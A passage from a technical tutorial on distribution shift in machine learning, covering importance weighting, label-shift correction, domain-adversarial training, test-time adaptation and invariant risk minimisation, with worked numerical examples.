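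A developer who knows the two age distributions can work out the second figure without a single label from the target. Each young person in the held-out data counts 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times, and each old person counts 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times. The same trick works for any inputs under covariate shift, where $P(y|x)$ stays the same:

$$R_{\text{use}}(f) = \int \ell(f(x),y)\,P(y|x)\,P_{\text{use}}(x)\,dx\,dy = \int \frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}\;\ell(f(x),y)\,P(y|x)\,P_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx\,dy$$

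The right-hand side is the average over the training distribution of the loss times a weight $w(x) = P_{\text{use}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$. This is importance weighting. It can correct a test score, and it can also change which model the developer ends up with. Suppose the model is a simple cut-off on a blood test, and there are two candidates:

| Cut-off | Error on young | Error on old | Ordinary average | Weighted average |
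|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 20% | 8% | 15.5% |
| High | 12% | 10% | 11.6% | 10.6% |

Ordinary training picks the low cut-off, while weighted training picks the high one, which works better in use. Weighting helps here because no single cut-off suits both groups. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the true relation. For such models, Shimodaira (2000) proved in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that the density ratio is the optimal weight, given enough data. If some setting does give the true relation, ordinary training also finds it with enough data, and the weights only add noise.

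With images or long patient records, nobody knows the two densities. One solution is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. If it gives an input a probability $c(x)$ of coming from the target, the weight is $c(x)/(1-c(x))$. In the example, a young person comes from the target with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8) = 0.27, which gives the same weight as before, 0.375. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe several other estimators and note that the accuracy of these estimators deteriorates badly when the two distributions are far apart. They also describe weighted cross-validation, which applies the same weights to the validation errors so that the chosen model settings suit the target too.

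### What the weights cost

Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few examples. In the age example, 200 old people carry 70% of the total weight. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 1,000 training examples, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 2,562.5, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 390. The weighted average is roughly as noisy as an ordinary average over 390 people drawn from the target.

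Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, proved that adding features to the input never raises the effective sample size in the large-sample limit. Extra features usually lower it, and can do so very quickly. If five independent yes-or-no features all shifted from 80/20 to 30/70, 1,000 examples would have an effective sample size of about nine. Maia Polo and Vicente also adapted a guarantee on the target error whose margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective fraction of the sample.

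Some of those features may have nothing to do with the label. For example, a change in the font of a hospital's date stamp alters the weights of its X-rays without affecting the diagnosis. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore train a network to compress each input into a few numbers that predict the label, then compute the weights from those numbers. Under their assumptions, the bound on the excess error shrinks with the sample size $n$ like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\beta$ measures how smooth the relevant functions are. With $\beta = 2$, halving the bound takes about 4,100 times as much data in 20 dimensions and 23 times as much in five. The compressed version must keep everything in the input that bears on the label. If it doesn't, the relation between the compressed input and the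 label may differ between source and target even when $P(y|x)$ does not.

A simpler remedy is to shrink the weights, by capping them or by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights in the age example become 0.61 and 1.87. The effective sample size rises from 390 to 747, but the weighted data are now 43% old instead of 70%. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on the severity of the shift, the noise and the degree of misspecification, among other things, all of which are unknown in practice. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that a few huge weights on rare examples can make the weighted loss unstable even when the estimated ratio looks right on average, which is a reason to watch the largest weights.

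Weighting can have little effect on deep networks. A large network can usually fit every training example, so it doesn't have to trade errors on young people against errors on old ones. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images that a network labelled as dogs. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average (after a majority vote over nine runs for each weight), while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%.

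Their explanation comes from linear models. When a straight line can separate the two classes, long training moves the line towards the position with the widest margin on both sides, which depends on where the points are and not on their weights. Penalising large parameters, known as L2 regularisation, restored part of the effect of weighting in the experiments. But the size of the correction then depends on the strength of the penalty, and there is no obvious way to choose a penalty that gives the intended weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reached consistent results. Importance weighting is therefore still a sound way to correct a test score, but a much less reliable way to train a large network.

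Nor does weighting by inputs help where $P(y|x)$ itself changes, as it does with the cows and camels.

### Correcting label shift from a confusion matrix

Under label shift, only the class frequencies change, so the developer needs one weight per class instead of one per input. But the developer has no labels from the target to count. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to recover the target's class frequencies from a classifier's mistakes.

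Take the flu example again, with a classifier that flags any patient who has both fever and cough. It flags 80% of flu patients and 10% of the others. In summer, when 5% of patients have flu, it flags 13.5% of everyone. In winter it flags 31%. If flu still causes the same symptoms, the classifier still flags 80% of flu patients and 10% of the others, so the winter flu rate $\pi$ must satisfy

$$0.8\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.31$$

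which gives $\pi$ = 30%. With more classes, the single equation becomes a system. Let $C$ be the confusion matrix, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of held-out source examples that the classifier puts in class $i$ and that really belong to class $j$. Let $\mu$ be the list of shares that the classifier assigns to each class in the target. Then

$$\mu = C\,w, \qquad w = C^{-1}\mu, \qquad w_j = \frac{P_{\text{use}}(y=j)}{P_{\text{train}}(y=j)}$$

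In the example, the weights are 6 for flu and 0.74 for everything else. Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier with these weights. A developer can also leave the model unchanged, multiply its output probabilities by the weights, and rescale them to add up to one. That turns the 30% summer probability for a patient with both symptoms into 77%, the right figure for winter. Because this method involves no retraining, it also avoids the fading that Byrd and Lipton found.

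The method requires three things: $P(x|y)$ must not change, every class in the target must occur in the source, and the matrix must be invertible. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate as long as its mistakes are known. Accuracy still matters for the precision of the estimate, though. With the classifier above, an error of one point in the winter flag rate shifts the estimated flu rate by about 1.4 points. If the classifier flagged 50% of flu patients and 45% of the others, the same error would shift the estimate by 20 points. In the general case, with $n$ labelled source examples, $m$ unlabelled target examples and $k$ classes, Lipton and colleagues proved that

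$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le \frac{C_0}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n} + \frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

where $C_0$ is a constant and $\sigma$, the smallest singular value of $C$, is close to zero when the classifier can barely tell some classes apart. The number of pixels or other input features doesn't appear in the bound at all, which is a large advantage over weighting by inputs.

Other estimators use maximum likelihood, choosing the class frequencies that make the target inputs most probable. According to *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), these methods substitute the classifier's output probabilities for the true ones, and earlier work had found that they do worse than using the confusion matrix when applied naively. The method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) instead revises its frequency estimates after each new example, and it consistently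 beat the best maximum-likelihood methods on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

Those benchmarks simulate pure label shift by resampling the classes, but real shifts rarely change only the class frequencies. *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues, 2026) transferred cell-type labels between a laboratory technique that measures separated cells and one that measures cells in intact tissue. The method requires the frequency of each cell type in the new data. It labelled 39.3% of cells correctly with the old frequencies and 71.8% with the true new ones. Frequencies estimated from the confusion matrix raised accuracy to only 45.1%, and those estimated by maximum likelihood to 40.9%. A change of technique alters what each type of cell looks like in the data, which breaks the assumption behind both estimators and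 probably explains most of the shortfall. A cruder estimate, based on a vote among each new cell's nearest labelled neighbours, reached 61.6%.

A developer can partly check for this kind of failure. If only the class frequencies have changed, reweighting the source classes to match the new frequencies should make the source inputs look like the target inputs. Lipton and colleagues suggest testing for this match, which requires no target labels.

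### A bound on the target error

Both corrections so far assume that one factor of the distribution stays exactly the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what one can guarantee without that assumption. Their answer for two-class problems, leaving out a term for sampling error, is

$$R_{\text{use}}(f) \;\le\; R_{\text{train}}(f) \;+\; \tfrac12\,d(P_{\text{train}},P_{\text{use}}) \;+\; \lambda$$

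The first term is the model's error on the source, which a held-out set measures.

The second term, half of $d$, measures the distance between the two input distributions for the kind of model in use. Any two models of that kind disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and the term is the largest difference between these fractions that any pair can produce. If some pair disagrees on 10% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs, and no pair shows a larger difference, the term is 15 percentage points. Estimating it takes only unlabelled data.

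The third term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single model of that kind can achieve, and measuring it requires target labels. If $\lambda$ is large, no single model of that kind does well on both source and target, and one trained with only source labels is unlikely to do well on the target.

To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. Whenever $f$ is wrong on a target input, either $f^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of $f$ is at most the target error of $f^*$ plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus $\tfrac12 d$. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example,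 with a source error of 5%, a distance term of 15 points and a $\lambda$ of 2%, the target error is at most 22%.

Researchers estimate a simpler version of the distance by training a classifier to tell source from target. If its error is $e$, the distance is about $2(1-2e)$, which runs from 0 for a classifier that can only guess to 2 for a perfect one. The distance is near 2 for the hospitals whose X-rays a network could tell apart almost without error. It is only about 0.12 for the old and new CIFAR-10 images, which a network could barely tell apart. Classifiers still did clearly worse on the new images, so a small measured distance does not guarantee that a model will score as well on the target as on the source.

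### Training features that hide their origin

A developer can't do much about the distance between two sets of raw images, but a neural network turns its input into internal features before it predicts anything, and training can change those features. If the source and target features look alike, the second term of the bound is small. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) builds this goal into training. Its network has three parts: a feature extractor, a label predictor that takes the features as input, and a domain classifier that uses the same features to predict whether the input came from the source or the target. Each training step goes as follows.

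1. The feature extractor processes a batch of labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs.
2. The label predictor makes predictions for the source inputs, which gives a label loss $L_y$.
3. The domain classifier guesses the origin of every input, which gives a domain loss $L_d$.
4. The label predictor and the domain classifier each adjust their own parameters to reduce their own loss.
5. The feature extractor adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to reduce $L_y$ and to *increase* $L_d$:

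$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - c\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ sets how strongly the extractor is trained to increase the domain classifier's loss. Only the minus sign before $c$ is unusual. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), an earlier paper on the method, obtained this sign by placing a "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. After training, the developer discards the domain classifier.

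Ganin and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on Amazon product reviews, where the source and target reviews cover different kinds of product, and on Office, a set of photographs of office objects from different sources. Their method has also failed, for example when transferring from MNIST's handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

### Matched features with the wrong labels

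Domain-adversarial training reduces the first two terms of the bound but does not control the third. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) used a very small example to show how much harm this can do, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*.

Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 above. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is right everywhere, so $\lambda$ is 0. Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But label 1 belongs to the upper half of the source features and the lower half of the target features. Any rule that is right about a feature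 value in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%, and a model with no errors on the source is wrong on every target input. The bound still holds, but the extractor has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and the developer has no way to detect the change.

A different extractor, one that replaced each target input $x$ by $2-x$, would have worked perfectly. The target features would again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but with label 1 in the upper half, as in the source. Both extractors reach zero source error and match the features perfectly. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data give no reason to prefer either one, so which one training finds depends on the network and on chance.

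Matching also fails when class frequencies differ between source and target. In the chest X-ray study, the pneumonia rate was 33 percentage points higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH. A classifier that uses perfectly matched features must flag the same share of images at both hospitals. Its error at each hospital is at least the difference between the share it flags and the share that is actually positive, so its two error rates add up to at least 33 points. Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off and concluded that adaptation should align the label frequencies as well. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that match features while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. That seems fair for exact matching, but a method that matches features only loosely can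 still help if the class frequencies are close.

### Adapting while the model is in use

Sometimes the developer no longer has the training data, or learns about the target only when its inputs start to arrive. Test-time adaptation addresses these cases by updating the model during use, based only on unlabelled inputs.

The simplest form of this approach re-estimates normalisation statistics. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. A network normally stores both numbers from training. If a new camera raises a feature's average from 10 to 16, the stored mean is wrong for the new pictures. Recomputing the mean from a batch of them removes the difference.

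The same step can increase errors when the proportions of the classes have changed but the camera hasn't. Suppose the feature averages 12 for cows and 8 for camels, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the network separates them at the overall mean. With equal numbers of each, the mean is 10 and the network misclassifies 2% of cows. In a batch with 90% cows, the recomputed mean is 11.6 and the network misclassifies 34% of them.

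Entropy minimisation adjusts the model to make its predictions on the target data more certain. The entropy of a prediction, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it is certain of one. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) recomputes the normalisation statistics, then adjusts the scale and offset of each normalised feature to lower the entropy on each incoming batch. On ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the average error was 59.5% without adaptation, 49.9% with recomputed statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent.

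Lower entropy doesn't always mean better predictions. A model that answers "cow" to everything with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, so the objective doesn't prevent that outcome. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptation methods on long streams of gradually changing corruptions. All but one of the established methods, including some designed to prevent such a collapse, eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Resetting the model to its original parameters at regular intervals did at least as well as the established methods.

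Test-time training uses a second task whose answers can be generated from the input itself. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trains a network both to classify pictures and to predict how far they have been rotated. When a new picture arrives, the method rotates it, updates the features shared by both tasks using the rotation task, and then classifies the picture. This avoids relying on the model's own labels, but it helps only if features that are better for judging rotation are also better for recognising the object.

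Recent work has not removed these weaknesses. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) identifies that current domain adaptation often struggles when target inputs are few or when spurious correlations dominate the source. With few target inputs, estimates of the distance between domains become unreliable, and so do the labels that a model assigns to target inputs for its own further training. When spurious correlations dominate the source, the model starts out relying on them, so adaptation builds on poor predictions. Tent also learns from its own predictions, so the second problem should affect it too.

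### What has to be available, and what has to stay fixed

Every method in this family needs data from the target, and most of them need the two distributions to overlap. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) list both as conditions of domain adaptation in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. If the training set contained no old people, the weight for an old person would be 0.7 divided by zero, and reweighting the young people would not show how well the model does on old ones. In Zhao's example, too, no source input lies near the target, so the source labels were not enough to tell the good extractor from the bad one.

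The developer also has to decide what to treat as fixed. Lipton and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb, which is to assume that $P(y|x)$ is stable when the inputs cause the label, and that $P(x|y)$ is stable when the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. This choice can matter more than the quality of the estimate. In the flu example, the share of patients with both symptoms rose from 13.5% to 31%. If $P(x|y)$ is stable, the flu rate is now 30%. If $P(y|x)$ is stable, a patient with both symptoms still has a 30% chance of flu and any other patient about a 1% chance, so the flu rate is only 10%. This could happen if another virus with the same symptoms were spreading and flu had become more common along with it. Both assumptions fit the symptom counts exactly, so collecting more counts would not show which is right. Testing 50 winter patients for flu probably would, because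 about 15 would have it under the first assumption and about five under the second.

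## The second view: rely only on relations that stay the same across environments

Developers often have no data from the place where people will use their model, but they may have data from several other places. Domain generalisation means training a model on several such sources, called domains or environments, for use on an unseen one.

Supporters of a causal approach argue that mechanisms persist when circumstances change. For example, cows look much the same in every country, but photos show them on grass more often in some countries than in others. A predictor that relies on the mechanism should therefore work equally well in every training environment. Supporters also make the reverse inference that if a predictor works equally well in every training environment, it probably relies on the mechanism and so should work in new environments too. Most objections concern this reverse inference.

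Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that standard practice discards the evidence needed to identify relations that stay the same across environments. For example, the handwritten digits in MNIST came from different writers, and the makers of the dataset shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes. Shuffling made the two sets more alike but removed the information about what is stable from one writer to the next.

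### A second country for the cows and camels

We'll call the training data in the cow-and-camel example country A. Now we add pictures from country B, where shape still matches the label 80% of the time but background matches it only 70% of the time, compared with 95% in country A. The table gives the share of pictures that really show a cow, depending on what the model looks at.

| What the picture contains | Country A | Country B | In use |
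|---|---|---|---|
| Cow shape | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Grass | 95% | 70% | 10% |
| Cow shape and grass | 99% | 90% | 31% |
| Cow shape and sand | 17% | 63% | 97% |

Only the relation between shape and label is the same in both countries, and a developer can see this without any data from the place where the model will be used. Ordinary training can't detect it because it pools the pictures from both countries. In the pooled data, the background matches the label 82.5% of the time, slightly more often than shape does, so the most accurate rule is still to follow the background.

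### A statistical test for causes

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns the same comparison into a formal test called invariant causal prediction. The test uses the fact that the distribution of a target variable given all its direct causes doesn't change when somebody interferes with other variables, including those causes, as long as nobody interferes with the target itself. If the set is missing one of the direct causes, the distribution may change.

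1. Take every possible subset of the candidate variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, fit a regression in each environment and test whether the coefficients and the size of the remaining errors are the same everywhere.
3. Discard the subsets that fail.
4. Report only the variables that appear in every surviving subset.

Let $S^*$ be the true set of causes, $\hat S$ the reported set and $\alpha$ the error rate of each test. Then

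$$\Pr(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The proof is that the true set passes its own test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and when it does, the intersection can't contain anything outside it.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the method often reports nothing. In the cow example, shape passes the test, while background alone and both clues together fail. But the empty set also passes, because cows appear in half the pictures in each country. The intersection of the passing sets is therefore empty. Suppose instead that 70% of the animals in country B were cow-shaped. The share of cows there would then be 62%, so the empty set would fail and the method would report shape. With only one environment, the method can never report anything.

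Peters and colleagues give a real example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more when experimenters had knocked out other genes than when they hadn't, so the empty set of predictors failed the invariance test. Once they accounted for the activity of a particular second gene, the difference was no longer significant. The method doesn't require anyone to specify what the interventions did, which is a large practical advantage, but its main results assume that no hidden variable influences both the target and its predictors.

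The test does not work well on photographs. It searches through subsets of the candidate variables, and even twenty variables have about a million subsets, while a photograph has far more pixels than that. Single pixels are also not causes of anything in the relevant sense.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The test also requires more to stay constant than prediction needs. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with a cause $x_1$, a target $y$ equal to $x_1$ plus noise, and an effect $x_2$ equal to $y$ plus noise of variance 1. Both $x_1$ and the noise in $y$ have variance 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. A regression on both variables gives $x_1$ a weight of 0.09 and $x_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment, and weights of 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A regression on $x_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. This is the relation worth keeping, but Peters and colleagues'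 test would reject it because its errors are larger in the second environment.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) asks only that the best predictor be the same everywhere. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. With $R_e$ for the expected risk in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

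The outer level searches for features that predict well. The inner level requires that, with those features fixed, $w$ be the best classifier in every environment. If $\Phi$ keeps the background, the best classifier for country A gives it more weight than the best classifier for country B does, so no single $w$ satisfies the condition.

Solving one optimisation problem inside another is hard for a large network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty. The network $\Phi$ now produces the prediction directly, and the classifier shrinks to one number $w$, fixed at 1, that multiplies it:

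$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \left[R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w\cdot\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The derivative is zero if making all the predictions slightly stronger or weaker would not reduce the loss in that environment. Suppose cow is coded as +1 and camel as −1, the loss is half the squared error, and the model outputs +0.65 for grass and −0.65 for sand. The output size that minimizes the loss is 0.9 in country A and 0.4 in country B, so the derivatives are −0.16 and +0.16, and the model is penalized in both. A model that outputs ±0.6 according to shape has a derivative of zero in both countries.

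### The Colored MNIST experiment

To test the penalty on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, the red and green digits mentioned earlier. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limits any rule based on shape to 75% accuracy. They coloured the digits so that colour matched the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments. The results are averages over ten runs.

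| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

With only two environments to compare, IRM achieved most of the improvement that a model gets from never seeing the colours, but the choice of settings weakens this result. According to *Fishr* (2021), a random search over 50 trials selected a penalty weight of about 91,257, which took effect after 190 training steps. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) reports that the original version works only if the penalty takes effect at roughly step 200 to 300, but that it worked consistently once batch normalisation was added.

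Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that the search picked the network with the best minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. Among networks with random settings, IRM still clearly beat ordinary training on test loss. But a developer who chose among those networks by their performance in the training environments would have picked one that did notably worse on the test than always predicting zero. So the penalty can make a network use shape, but a developer can't tell from the training data which settings make it do so.

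Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a simpler method related to IRM. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) describes it as penalising the variance of the risks across environments. The background rule has errors of 5% and 30% in the two countries, an average of 17.5% and a variance of about 0.016, while the shape rule has an error of 20% in both and a variance of zero. When the weighted variance is added to the average error, the shape rule has the lower total once the penalty weight exceeds 1.6. But requiring equal errors is stricter than requiring the same relation. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the correct rule would be penalised because its squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

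### How many environments are enough

Two environments can reveal one spurious feature, but photographs have many. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied data with some features whose relation to the label is fixed and $d_e$ others whose average within each class depends on the environment. They assumed unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, and that the inputs and the representation are both linear in these features. Under these assumptions, they proved that IRM recovers the right predictor if $E > d_e$. If $E \le d_e$, IRM relies on features that vary, and some predictor that uses only those features has lower training risk than the right one.

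Suppose there are two spurious features, grass and bright light, equally noisy everywhere. Their average strengths in cow pictures are 3 and 1 in country A, and 1 and 3 in country B. Their sum is 4 in both countries, so it looks invariant. In a new country with strengths of −3 and −1, the sum is −4, and a model that relies on it would tend to classify cows as something else. A third training country with strengths of 2 and 5 would have shown that the sum varies, because there it is 7. In general, each training environment adds one equation that an invariant combination of features must satisfy, and with too few equations, some combination of spurious features satisfies them all.

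Arjovsky and colleagues had already called their linear guarantee pessimistic, because it requires more environments as the representation grows, and said that two were often enough in practice. Kamath and colleagues proved part of this. For data with two clues, like the cow pictures, any two environments that differ in how strongly the background is tied to the label are enough to identify every invariant predictor. More generally, they showed that with finitely many possible inputs and labels, a predictor that is exactly invariant across almost any two environments is invariant across all of them if the distributions vary analytically, meaning that power series can describe the variation locally. Continuity alone isn't enough, because the relation may change direction just outside the training range.

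Another reply is that the variety of the environments matters more than their number. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure variety by a number $\gamma$, roughly the largest difference between environments in the average of a spurious feature. In one linear setting, with $d$ features in all, of which $k$ are stable, recovery becomes possible when the number of examples per environment reaches about

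$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each, so the total stays the same. Doubling the differences between them cuts the total to a quarter. This is useful for collecting data, but it doesn't refute Rosenfeld and colleagues. The formula assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction, and $E$ environments can differ in at most $E-1$ independent directions, so it also requires more environments than spurious features.

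Zhou and colleagues also show that the stable feature may be too hard to compute even when the data contain enough information to identify it. They construct data from only two environments in which an exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm can, provided that recovering a hidden combination of a few variables is as hard as they assume. Comparing environments doesn't help find the predictive feature, although the spurious one is easy to expose. Because the result covers worst cases, it is only a possible explanation when an invariant method fails in practice, and Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how varied the environments are before blaming the algorithm.

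### What flexible networks can get away with

In their most damaging result, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a non-linear predictor can behave almost exactly like the right one on the training environments and nearly minimise the penalised objective, yet still act like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input from a sufficiently different environment. If the spurious correlations reverse in that environment, its accuracy is close to zero. With many features, the inputs from each environment concentrate in a small region, so a flexible network can use shape inside those regions and background everywhere else without any training example revealing it.

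This proves only that such a predictor exists, and training might never find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the proof also relies on environments that hardly overlap. In Colored MNIST, both training environments contain red and green versions of every digit, so there is little opportunity for this kind of failure.

Hospitals are a less favourable case for IRM. Its condition compares only feature values that occur in more than one environment, and a metal token found in only one hospital's X-rays is not such a value. A model could recognise the hospital and predict a 34% chance of pneumonia for every Mount Sinai X-ray and 1% for every NIH one. Given only that feature, these are the best possible predictions at each hospital, so the model satisfies the condition exactly, although it is useless on X-rays from Indiana. Treating the two hospitals as environments would therefore not by itself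 have prevented the failure that Zech and colleagues found.

### The gap between the objective and the penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor that isn't invariant could still have both a low penalty and a low ordinary loss. Kamath and colleagues found one in a problem almost identical to Colored MNIST. One clue is right 90% of the time in every environment. The other is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. The table gives the losses (half the squared error) with unlimited data.

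| Method | Training, 80% | Training, 75% | Test, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, penalty at full strength | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalised version does worse than ordinary training on the kind of shift it was designed for. Its predictor outputs 0.956 when the clues agree, and 0.294 in favour of the stable clue when they disagree. In the 80% environment the best values would be 0.946 and 0.385, so the output is slightly too strong in the common case and much too weak in the rare one. Scaling both outputs by the same number would improve one and worsen the other by the same amount, so the derivative is zero and so is the penalty. The same cancellation happens in every environment of this family. Adding any number of training environments in which the unstable clue is right more than 72% of the time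 therefore leaves the predictor unchanged.

The cow example happens to avoid this problem. Kamath and colleagues analyze only predictors that treat the two classes symmetrically, and for these the equations have the extra solution only when the stable clue is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time. Shape is wrong 20% of the time in the cow example and 25% of the time in Colored MNIST. The failure therefore appears when the stable clue is good, a situation that a developer would probably not think to worry about. The effect was milder in real networks. On a version of Colored MNIST with these percentages, the penalty and ordinary training did about equally well.

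The original objective also has problems. Correlations estimated from a finite sample are all slightly off, so probably no useful predictor is exactly invariant. When Kamath and colleagues changed the percentages in three environments by half a percentage point or less, fully enforcing the penalty left only the predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate penalty still works despite such noise, but there is no principled way to choose its strength. If two predictors are invariant, the objective can also pick the one that does better in training but worse later, although in Kamath and colleagues' example the losses differ by at most 0.03.

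### Does a model need invariant features at all?

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that domain-invariant representations, meaning features whose distribution is the same in every domain, are neither necessary nor sufficient for success in new domains. Feature alignment aims to produce such features. IRM instead requires the relation between features and label to stay the same, so the conclusion doesn't apply to it directly.

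Their evidence that invariance isn't sufficient comes from a modified Colored MNIST with five domains, each with its own colours. Almost every method, including ordinary training, produced features that were indistinguishable across the training domains, but features from new domains were still easy to tell apart, and error in those domains was usually above 80%. One method reached invariance across all the domains at the right penalty strength, and its error in new domains fell to 9%, the same as in training. Invariance that extends to the new domain can evidently help a great deal, but developers can enforce it only on the domains they have.

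A model can work in a new hospital even when its features reveal where each image came from, so invariant features aren't always necessary. The evidence comes from Camelyon17, a set of 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, where the task is to detect tumours. An ordinarily trained network was wrong on 28.7% of images from the test hospital. Galstyan and colleagues froze the features of a network trained on ImageNet and trained only its final layer on the hospital data. The features made it easy to tell the hospitals apart, but the error was only 7.7%. Training the final layer with the IRM penalty gave an error of 8.1%. The frozen network had a different architecture and had seen far more images, so its lower error doesn't show that invariance does harm.

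Arjovsky and colleagues expected ordinary training to do well on many image tasks. When people label photographs by looking at them, the picture almost determines the label, so $P(y|x)$ is already stable. They saw more room for invariance to help when the label comes from another source, as when an X-ray is labeled with the result of a later biopsy. This may partly explain why IRM has shown little advantage on standard benchmarks, which a later section discusses.

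### When the stable relation changes too

All of these methods assume that some useful relation really is constant. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, address cases in which it isn't, so that even the features that matter have a different relation to the label in each domain. Their method learns content features for predicting the label and style features for recognising the domain, then freezes both. It fits a separate classifier on the content features for each training domain and stores a summary of that domain's style. When unlabelled inputs from a new domain arrive, it measures the distance $d_e$ from their style to each stored summary, keeps the $K$ nearest domains, and averages their classifiers' outputs with weights

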